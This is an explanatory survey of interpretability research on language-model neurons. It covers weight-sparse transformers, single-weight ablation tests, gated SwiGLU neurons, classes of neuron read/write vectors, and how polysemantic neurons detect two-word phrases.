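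Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

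### When does a single weight matter?

Pruning starts from a task, so it can't show what else a weight does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead set one MLP weight to zero in the full model and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at every token. They collected the positions with the largest divergence, up to 90% of the total. They then gave a large language model these positions, with eight tokens of context on either side, and had it write short Python functions to predict where the weight matters. One function returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

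To score a function f, they compare several versions of the model by cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Let CE₀ be the loss of the intact model and ΔCE the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. CE_f is the loss when the weight works only where f is true, and CE_not-f the loss when it works only where f is false. Then

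recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE,

inverse = 1 − (CE_not-f − CE₀) / ΔCE.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it at "import" and "from" lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1. The overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.9. A weight passes if it scores 0.75 or above.

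A function that is always true would have a perfect recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0 while explaining nothing, so a function is allowed to be true at no more than half of all positions. Under this limit, a function that picks positions at random has a recovery of at most about 0.5. If a weight affected only the prediction at its own position, recovery and inverse would always add up to 1. Their sum is close to 1 in most of the published examples, but it can differ when attention carries the weight's effect to later tokens.

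The language model writes up to 100 functions per weight and the best one is chosen, so some will fit their text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore cut each collection of text into twelve slices, chose the function on one slice, and scored it again on the others. The strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score on ten fresh slices is at least 0.75 and clearly higher than noise would produce.

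| Model | Passes on the same text | Passes on one fresh slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All figures are shares of the nonzero MLP weights that the researchers sampled. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times the robust rate of the dense one. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column with a single fresh slice. The stricter test more than halved the rate for OpenAI's model too, so most of its nonzero weights still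 lack a description that passes that test.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the effects. In a dense model a function is spread over many weights, so removing one of them barely changes the loss, and dividing by a tiny ΔCE gives a noisy score. In the sparse models about a quarter of the weights with a large effect were robustly interpretable, while the dense models had hardly any such weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects, which suggests that effect size isn't the whole explanation. The order of the four models stayed the same when other language models wrote the functions, but the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points, so the 15% partly depends on how good the language model is at writing them.

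They also count the zeros as explained, and so conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. In a model with 99% zeros, this would be true even if none of the remaining weights made sense, so the rates for nonzero weights are the better measure.

### Neuron 863 and neuron 2461

Neuron 863, the double-quote detector, has only four nonzero input weights in the full model. The descriptions of all four concern double quotes, in settings such as an assignment, a dictionary or a documentation string. The weight from channel 207, which the pruned circuit uses, scores 0.99. This supports OpenAI's account of the neuron with a test that doesn't depend on pruning. Another of the weights scores 1.00, but removing it has so little effect that the score means almost nothing. Neuron 2790, which detects single quotes, has three input weights. The one from channel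 205 scores 0.98, but another, which the language model described as single-quoted items in a list, scores only 0.34.

A weight's score depends heavily on what the functions describing it can refer to. For example, another weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing mark while a string is still open. When the functions could look only at the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When they could look back eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. A weight that depends on something further back, or on meaning, would fail the test even if a person could explain it in a sentence, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as a lower bound. However, even a perfect score shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

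A third neuron in OpenAI's model, number 1863, fires on numbers and has nine input weights. Some of these weights matter for single digits and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The neuron is therefore an "either" gate with several narrower inputs, and "detects numbers" is a fair summary.

Neuron 2461, in the second MLP layer of Drori's sparse model, is much harder to summarise because it has 86 nonzero input weights. It fires on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", so someone who looked only at its activations would call it a speech-verb detector. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 weights with the largest effects and sorted them into five groups.

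| Role | Weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the pre-activation for speech verbs | 6 | "said", "whispered", "called", "shouted" |
| Lower it for verbs of thinking | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood" |
| Lower it for modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Respond to punctuation | 7 | commas and full stops between clauses |
| Respond to particular words | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

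Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that the negative weights are there because verbs of thinking may resemble verbs of speech in the residual stream. A simplified neuron might compute ReLU(speech − thinking − 1). "Said" has a speech value of 2 and a thinking value of 0, so the neuron outputs 1. "Thought" has a value of 1.5 for both, because it partly resembles a speech verb, so the neuron outputs 0. Without the negative weight, it would output 0.5. This is the "first without second" gate, used to correct for overlap between two features.

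The study also found that "is" and "are" push the pre-activation down to around −7. This hardly changes the neuron's output, because the average pre-activation is −2, where GELU already gives only about −0.05.

The grouping is partly a judgement. The weight for modal verbs has a recovery of 0.27, far below the pass mark, but the researchers kept its label because the description fits with those of related weights. They left out the other 66 weights because each had an effect too small to measure. Many small contributions can still add up to a large one, so the five groups explain the strongest influences on the neuron but perhaps not all of its behaviour. They still describe the neuron better than either "speech-verb detector" or a list of 86 numbers. One weight per meaning is enough to explain neuron 863, while neuron 2461 needs groups of weights with a common role.

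### What carries over to ordinary models

The models in these studies were under unusual pressure to keep concepts apart, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to networks without that pressure. The best evidence that they do apply comes from the bracket-counting circuit, which estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the circuit should misclassify long nested lists as flat. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This suggests a shared weakness and perhaps a shared algorithm, although the dense models could have failed for some other reason.

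Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations, called bridges. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, took the change that would turn "double" into "single" on one channel of the sparse model, and translated it into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, to make the model end a line with a colon, worked less well. The quote experiment is good evidence that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark along some direction and uses it. It doesn't show that the dense model has anything like neuron 863, because training had pushed the sparse model to match this particular dense model, and the edit would work just as well if the dense model spread quote type over hundreds of neurons.

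Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly. Their losses on individual tokens have a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weaker evidence, since two models can have high loss on the same token for different reasons.

The robust rates of 1.5% and 0.4% suggest that looking at single weights will reveal little about dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their test to dense models once researchers find better units than the raw weights. *Interpreting LM Parameters*, from the company Goodfire, looks for such units by splitting a trained model's parameters into simpler parts. Whole neurons may be more useful units than single weights, since Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the neurons of models without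 sparse training.

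## Neurons with two input weight vectors in current language models

In most current language models, each neuron has two input weight vectors and multiplies the two values computed from them. Noam Shazeer proposed several such designs in 2020, and one called SwiGLU worked particularly well. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, though the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood.

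For an input x, the neuron computes a gate reading g = w_gate · x and an up reading u = w_up · x. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u.

SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies g by 1/(1 + e^−g), a number between 0 and 1. The result is about 2.86 at g = 3 and −0.14 at g = −3, and it never falls below about −0.28, so SiLU resembles a ReLU with a shallow dip below zero. Google's Gemma models use GELU instead, which has a similar shape. The up reading does not pass through a function like this and can be strongly negative. As before, the neuron adds its output weights, multiplied by a, to the residual stream.

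### What the product detects

| Gate reading g | Up reading u | g + u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −8.6 |
| −3 | 3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| −3 | −3 | −6 | 0.4 |

A ReLU neuron with input weights w_gate + w_up would respond equally to the inputs in the top three rows, because its output depends only on the sum of the two readings. The gated neuron's output is nonzero only when both readings are nonzero, so it can fire on two weak features and still ignore a single strong one, which the ReLU "both" neuron cannot do. If the gate vector reads one feature and the up vector reads another, two features at strength 1 give an activation of 0.73, and either feature alone gives 0 however strong it is.

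A gated neuron can detect when exactly one of two features is present, which no single ReLU neuron can do. Let g = x1 + x2 and u = 2 − x1 − x2. With neither feature present, g is zero, and with both present, u is zero, so the activation is zero in both cases. With exactly one present, it is 0.73. This works because the neuron has two flat boundaries, g = 0 and u = 0. The constant 2 has to come from a bias or, in models without biases, from the input itself.

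The sign of the activation also matters. If the output weights promote the word "review", an activation of 8.6 makes the word more likely, and an activation of −8.6 suppresses it just as strongly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found that, across about 175 concepts, the signs of neuron activations distinguished words that belong to a concept from other words, even though multiplying two readings could have made the signs uninformative.

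Treating SiLU as a ReLU ignores its small negative values, which can matter. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output weights point away from "again". On the word "once", where "again" would be a plausible next word, the gate reading is slightly negative and the up reading is positive. The activation is therefore slightly negative, so the neuron subtracts its output weights and promotes "again". *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) also reports neurons that use negative pre-activations to distinguish similar inputs with different syntax.

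### One neuron as two detectors

When the gate reading is well above zero, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to gu. Multiplying out the squares shows that

gu = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4.

Here g + u is the dot product of the input with w_gate + w_up, and g − u is its dot product with w_gate − w_up. At g = u = 3 the formula gives (36 − 0)/4 = 9, close to the exact value of 8.6. At g = 6 and u = 0 it gives (36 − 36)/4 = 0. A strong positive activation therefore requires the input to have a large dot product with the sum of the two vectors and a small one with their difference, and a strong negative activation requires the reverse.

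We can see the same thing by rotating an input of fixed length r in the plane of the two vectors. Suppose the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the input makes an angle θ with the gate vector. Then g = r cos θ and u = r sin θ, so gu = (r²/2) sin 2θ. This product is zero when the input points along either vector alone, highest at 45 degrees, along their sum, and lowest at −45 degrees, along their difference. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses the more general result that, without SiLU, any output of such a layer is a weighted sum of squared readings along perpendicular directions, where the weights can be positive or negative.

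Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reach the sum and difference by asking which small change to the input would raise the activation fastest. For a large gate reading, that direction is approximately

u · w_gate + g · w_up.

At (3, 3) this is three times the sum of the vectors, and at (3, −3) it is three times their difference, w_up − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two detectors, one for each sign of the activation, with opposite output weights. By this count, a layer of Gemma 3 4B with 10,240 neurons has 20,480 detectors. They use this count when comparing neurons with transcoder features.

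The argument holds only when g and u are similar in size. At g = 6 and u = 1, the direction is w_gate + 6 w_up, so the neuron is sensitive almost entirely to the up vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that, at strong activations, the average direction roughly matched the prediction. At these activations, the gate reading was usually positive, and the up reading was positive about as often as it was negative.

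But a large reading along the sum does not guarantee a strong activation. Since (g − u)² is never negative, gu can be at most (g + u)²/4. A sum of 6 therefore allows an activation of up to about 9, but it may also be zero, as in the table. This makes the two-detector picture much more useful for inferring what must be true when a neuron fires strongly than for predicting whether it will. Shabalin and Piotrowski study only strong activations and suspect that weak ones could be just as interpretable.

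The two detectors are equally strong only if the gate and up vectors are at right angles. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine c, an input of length 1 can raise gu to (1 + c)/2 or lower it to −(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 the positive detector is three times as strong as the negative one, and at c = 1 the negative one disappears. Gerstner and Schütze found that most cosines were near zero in the 12 models they examined, which supports counting two detectors per neuron. But *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the two vectors align steadily during training, so the count may be less accurate for some models than for others.

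A neuron's two input weight vectors can also represent more than two concepts, because a gate vector can be polysemantic on its own. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split single weight vectors into several directions that each line up with a small set of tokens. They had a language model describe each direction found in a gate vector and write texts that fit the description. Depending on the model and layer, these texts activated the neuron significantly more than unrelated texts for 46–71% of the directions, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline.

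### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

To see how a neuron's effect relates to what activates it, Gerstner and Schütze compared the gate, up and output vectors of every neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They sorted the neurons into six classes, treating two vectors as similar if their cosine is above 0.5, opposite if it is below −0.5, and unrelated otherwise. The shares in the table come from their counts for the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B.

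| Class | Output and up vectors | Output and gate vectors | Effect | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Similar or opposite | Strengthens a direction it detects | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Strengthens what the up vector reads if the gate is open | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Similar or opposite | Weakens a direction it detects | 0.2% |
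| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens what the up vector reads if the gate is open | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Similar or opposite | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the up reading | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction unlike either one it reads | 54.6% |

A neuron's class does not depend on the sign of the cosine between its output and gate vectors. Reversing both the up vector and the output vector changes that sign, but the activation also changes sign, so the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream.

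The classes are spread unevenly over the layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and the share rises to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The few in late layers are more often proportional change or depletion neurons. The other models show the same general shift from strengthening to weakening, with some peculiarities. In the first layer of Yi-6B, 68% of neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, and in the tenth layer of OLMo-1B, 17% are conditional depletion neurons.

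Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the enrichment neurons in early-middle layers add related information to a concept, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", and that late depletion neurons remove information that the next prediction doesn't need. They had not yet tested this by ablation. They also point out that earlier work on GPT-2, which has no gates, found what they call depletion neurons mostly in early layers, so results from older models may not apply to current ones.

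These similarities are very unlikely to have arisen by chance. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.016, far below 0.5. But the class names make the vectors sound more similar than they are. If the output and up vectors have a cosine of 0.6, only 36% of the output vector's squared length lies along the up vector, so most of what the neuron writes is in a direction the up vector doesn't read.

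The "orthogonal output" class has the opposite problem. Suppose the gate and up vectors are at right angles and the output vector has a cosine of 0.45 with each. Both values are below the threshold, so the neuron is classed as writing something unrelated to its input. Yet its output has a cosine of 0.64 with the sum of the two vectors, the direction to which the neuron responds most strongly. Gerstner and Schütze found that many neurons in this class lean towards their input directions, without forming a separate cluster.

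### A neuron that completes "here or there"

Neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B belongs to the orthogonal output class. To interpret it, Gerstner and Schütze compared its vectors with the directions the model uses to score each possible next token. They also searched 20 million tokens of training text for the places where the neuron responded most strongly.

The gate vector lines up with "here" and "therein", the up vector with "here" and "in", and the output vector with "there". The neuron's strongest activation in the sample, 14.4, came at the end of "here or", just before "there". Its strongest negative activation was only −2.3, so the positive detector seems to matter much more than the negative one. The gate vector also points away from "there", which suggests that the neuron contributes most when the model isn't already predicting that word.

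Both input vectors detect the same kind of thing, a place word such as "here", but their cosine is −0.03. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with a concept at (1, 1). A neuron that used (1, 0) for both readings would have a positive activation large enough to matter on half the plane. Using a different vector for each reading shrinks that region to the quarter where both readings are positive, so the neuron can detect the concept more precisely. The concept's direction (1, 1) is also the sum of the two vectors, which is where Shabalin and Piotrowski would look for it.

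Double checking limits what the classes can show, because two vectors with a cosine near zero may still stand for related concepts. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge this, and also that their case studies could be seen as cherry-picked. They chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, and offer their readings only as possible explanations. The counts cover every neuron, but the evidence that the classes correspond to meaningful behaviour comes from a much smaller, hand-picked sample.

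### Tracing an activation to earlier neurons

Ordinary models rarely have channels as clear as those in OpenAI's weight-sparse model, so a neuron's raw input weights are hard to read. But the vector in the residual stream is a sum of known parts, namely the token's embedding (the vector the model assigns to it at the start), the outputs of earlier neurons and the outputs of attention layers. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, use this to rewrite a neuron's pre-activation as

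z = Σ c_s (w · v_s) / Z + b.

Here c_s is the activation of an earlier component s, v_s is its output vector, and Z is the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before the layer. The formula has the same form as the earlier sum over features, but uses the output vectors of earlier components instead of unknown feature directions.

To find the components that most affect a neuron, Knittel and Pfister multiply the squared dot product (w · v_s)² by the variance of c_s / Z across ordinary text. A component with a dot product of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 1. A component with a dot product of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores only 0.04, because its contribution hardly changes from one token to the next. They keep the highest-scoring components, set the others to their average activations, and compare the new pre-activation with the original.

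The tests covered four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small gated model. With 5% of the earlier components kept, the new pre-activation still distinguished active from inactive tokens with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen active token ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is chance. Keeping a random 25% gave only about 0.70–0.86 in the middle layers, which shows that the choice of components matters.

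A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 earlier neurons and attention components, so 5% is still around 2,150. Far fewer contribute on any one token, because most neurons are inactive most of the time. Knittel and Pfister found that silencing all but the most active 5% of earlier neurons barely changed the scores. They describe their percentages as upper bounds because a better selection method might need fewer components.

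They then applied the selections in every layer at once, so that errors could build up through the model, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Predictions changed little at moderate levels of pruning. Below a certain point, choosing components separately for each neuron lost much of its advantage over keeping the same high-variance components for all neurons. That point was between 10% and 5% for the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% for the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen.

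The single-neuron result is weaker than it looks for gated models. In Qwen, that test covers only the gate, and a gate reading of 3 can give an activation of 8.6, 0 or −8.6, depending on the up reading. Predicting that the gate is open therefore isn't enough to predict what the neuron will add to the residual stream. The whole-model test restricted both readings, which may partly explain why Qwen needed more components.

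When the channels themselves mean nothing, researchers can still start from the ranking and examine the earlier neurons with the largest influence, much as Olah and colleagues explained the car detector through windows and wheels. This works only as well as they understand those earlier neurons, many of which may be polysemantic. The first layer is easier because its pre-activations depend mainly on the embeddings of the token and its position. Keeping only 1% of the other components changed these pre-activations little, so researchers can describe much of those neurons' input directly in terms of the text.

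## Two-word phrases in language models

The early layers of a language model compute features close to the input text, so the simplest combinations to look for there are pairs of neighbouring words. "Social security" means something that neither word means alone, and the model receives it as two tokens that it has to combine. A neuron that detects the phrase must fire on "social security" but not on "social life" or "national security". Such examples are easy to collect, so phrases are a convenient test of single neurons.

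A neuron at "security" has no direct access to the previous word, but an attention head that attends to the previous position can add "the previous word was 'social'" to the residual stream there. The neuron then only has to act as a "both" gate for the two words. Each word is either present or absent, so one strong input is much less likely to be mistaken for two weak ones.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that detect two-word phrases in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of language models. The seven models they studied have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons, which use GELU and have no gates. Each layer's attention heads and neurons work in parallel, so neurons in the first layer (layer 0) receive information only about the current token, and phrase detection can start only in the second (layer 1).

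### Probes that can use only a few neurons

The researchers began with the thousand most common word pairs in a large text collection and removed those in which one word strongly predicts the other. They then picked 21 of the remaining phrases by hand, including "prime factors", "living room" and "side effects". For each phrase they collected 2,000 short texts that end with it and 8,000 that end with a near miss. In half of the near misses only the first word matches the phrase, and in the other half only the second word does.

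They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, but a sparse probe can use at most k. It computes a weighted sum of those k activations, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. With k = 1, the probe only sets a threshold on one neuron's activation.

Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of the Pythia model with a billion parameters has 8,192 neurons and about 92 billion possible groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons by how much their average activation differed between texts with and without the feature. In their most thorough method, they searched for the best group among the top 50 neurons.

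They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the probe detects):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a probe flags 1,900 of the 2,000 texts with the phrase and 400 of the 8,000 near misses. Its precision is 1,900/2,300, or 0.83, its recall is 0.95, and its F1 is 0.88. A probe that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.33.

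| Neurons allowed (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F1, neurons from the thorough search | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Mean F1, random neurons | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

These averages cover more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, so they don't measure how well the probes did on phrases alone. On average, one well-chosen neuron provides most of the accuracy that eight can. But even eight random neurons reach 0.76, so a fairly good score is weak evidence that a neuron is dedicated to a feature. The number of neurons the probes needed for phrases changed surprisingly little with model size.

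### One neuron, many phrases

For each phrase, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that separated it from the near misses almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In ten billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on parts of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The probes did not reveal this because the near misses for "prime factors" all contain "prime" or "factors".

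Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. The paper shows three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security" but otherwise mostly to different things. Some other inputs activate one of the three more strongly than "social security" does, yet the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. Invented numbers show how this works:

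| Phrase | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| prime factors | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| credit card | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| living room | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| social life | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A later neuron that adds the three activations with a bias of −4 would fire only for "social security", although none of the three neurons responds most strongly to that phrase.

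The method would fail if "prime factors" and "credit card" could occur at the same position, since their sum would also be 6. But a token can complete only one two-word phrase at a time. In the image classifier, by contrast, a dog and a car could appear together and confuse neurons that represented both. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes phrases unusually well suited to superposition, and that combining tokens through shared neurons is one of the main functions of early layers. (How many pairs a layer can compute this way is a mathematical question that a later section takes up.)

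Several neurons can detect a feature better than one even without superposition. For example, a probe for "athlete" might need several neurons if the model had a separate neuron for each sport that responded to nothing else. Here, each neuron activates for a wide range of unrelated phrases, which rules out this explanation. Several neurons might also do better because the phrase directions don't line up with individual neurons. To test this, the researchers compared the best 50 neurons in a layer with the best 50 of many random weighted combinations of neurons. The single neurons identified phrases better, so the phrase directions line up with neurons to some extent.

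These results show that the information is available in the neurons, but not that later layers use the sum. In the same study, ablating neurons that indicate a person's gender or occupation one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts.

Other models may have more specialised neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found that many early neurons detect particular tokens or short sequences. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a large, varied collection of text. It is a little surprising that a model would share neurons among phrases while leaving so many unused, so a shortage of neurons probably doesn't fully explain sharing in every model.

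### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Their argument starts from an idealised case in which n features, only one of which is present at a time, share two dimensions. The feature vectors all have length α and lie at equal angles around a circle. Each feature has its own ReLU neuron, which uses the feature's vector as its input weights. When another feature is present at an angle θ, the neuron's pre-activation is α² cos θ + b. For the neuron to output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the nearest neighbours, the values must satisfy

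α² + b = 1 and α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)), and the bias is then 1 − α².

| Features in two dimensions | Length of the weight vector | Bias | Length × bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 | −9.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −19.4 | −87.8 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −505.8 | about −11,400 |

As the circle fills up, neighbouring features become harder to distinguish. The weights have to grow to turn a small difference in angle into a difference of 1, and the bias has to cancel the large value that remains. Gurnee and colleagues use the product in the last column as their measure of superposition. The formula they print gives only the bias, but the product falls even faster, so their argument still holds. In all seven models, this product differed strikingly in the early layers, in the direction the construction predicts.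 They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

This evidence is suggestive at best, as the paper acknowledges. The construction has one neuron per feature, so it describes features crowded together in the neurons' input but doesn't show that the neurons themselves are shared. A neuron that fires only when both words of a single phrase are present also needs a negative bias, so a layer of neurons that each detect one phrase would show part of the same pattern. The polysemantic neurons are much more direct evidence.

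### A neuron for French text

Gurnee and colleagues expected broad properties of a text, such as its language, to have dedicated neurons. These properties affect so many predictions that avoiding interference may be worth a whole neuron. They are also harder than phrases to store in shared neurons, because the evidence for them builds up gradually and they can occur with many other features.

The researchers looked for these context neurons by averaging each neuron's activation over passages from European Parliament proceedings and training probes to recognise the language. A neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have a high average in French, so they checked individual tokens. Some neurons fired on French tokens in general and rarely on anything else. A neuron in a middle layer of another model responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

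Setting one neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and barely changed it for other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating a single context neuron raised the loss in its context by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so other neurons may perform much of the same function.

The ablation makes the evidence for these neurons stronger than the evidence for the phrase neurons, but it can't show that they respond to nothing else. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. A random sample would miss a sufficiently rare trigger, and the phrase neurons seemed just as selective until the researchers tested them on more text.

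A context neuron can also help detect phrases. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) followed a neuron for German text through training and found that later neurons combine its signal with the nearby tokens. The neuron appeared early, but the model barely relied on it when first learning to predict common German three-token sequences. The effect of ablating it grew from 0.4% at the 20th saved checkpoint to more than 10% at the 100th.

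### A larger test in 2026

Shabalin and Piotrowski returned to phrases because these were the tasks where transcoder features consistently did better than neurons. From a billion tokens of web text, they collected 11,614 word pairs that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough near misses. They kept the 1,500 pairs with the highest pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. The lowest value among these pairs was 5.26, or about 190 times the chance rate if the logarithm is natural. For each pair, they used 1,600 texts with the phrase and 1,600 near misses.

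They scored the probes by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a random text with the phrase gets a higher value than a random near miss. For each phrase, they also took the best single neuron or feature in the first six layers, found the web text that activated it most strongly, and checked whether that text contained the phrase.

| Units tested | AUC with one unit, mean per layer | AUC with eight units, mean per layer | Strongest example contains the phrase |
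|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean AUC of 0.988 for the neurons. This figure is probably for several neurons combined, because the results for each layer show that a single neuron in Gemma 3 4B averages below 0.9. Even so, the neurons separate phrases strikingly well, given that almost none of them responds most strongly to the target phrase.

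The three invented neurons above show how both results can be true. The first neuron outputs 2 for "social security" and 0 for "social life". If it also outputs 0 for the other near misses, its AUC is 1. "Prime factors" activates it more strongly but appears in neither group of test texts, so it can't lower the AUC. But in ordinary text, "prime factors" activates the neuron most strongly, so the neuron fails the second check.

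The rarity of phrases makes the difference even larger. Suppose a neuron passes a threshold on 95% of the occurrences of a phrase and on 1% of all other tokens. If near misses behave like other tokens, the test yields 1,520 correct detections and 16 false ones, so 99% of the detections are correct. But if the phrase occurs 3,000 times in a billion tokens, a million tokens of ordinary text would yield about three correct detections and 10,000 false ones.

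The second check is strict. If one neuron is the best choice for 50 phrases, its single strongest example will usually contain at most one of them, so the other 49 fail even if the neuron responds to all of them. A result near 0% is therefore good evidence against dedicated phrase neurons, but it is compatible with the shared code that Gurnee and colleagues described. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer and the sample has 11,614 common pairs, so there are too few neurons for each pair to have its own in one layer. A single gated neuron can detect a pair, so the lack of dedicated detectors is not due to a limit on what one neuron can compute.

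The 75.6% for Gemma's transcoder is harder to interpret, because the result depends heavily on the transcoder's training. The Qwen transcoder in the table was trained to work even with only part of its dictionary. An ordinary transcoder for the same model had a similar AUC, but only 2.6% of its strongest examples contained the phrase. Since the model was the same, the percentage can't simply be the share of phrases that the model represents separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents the phrase features that transcoders find.

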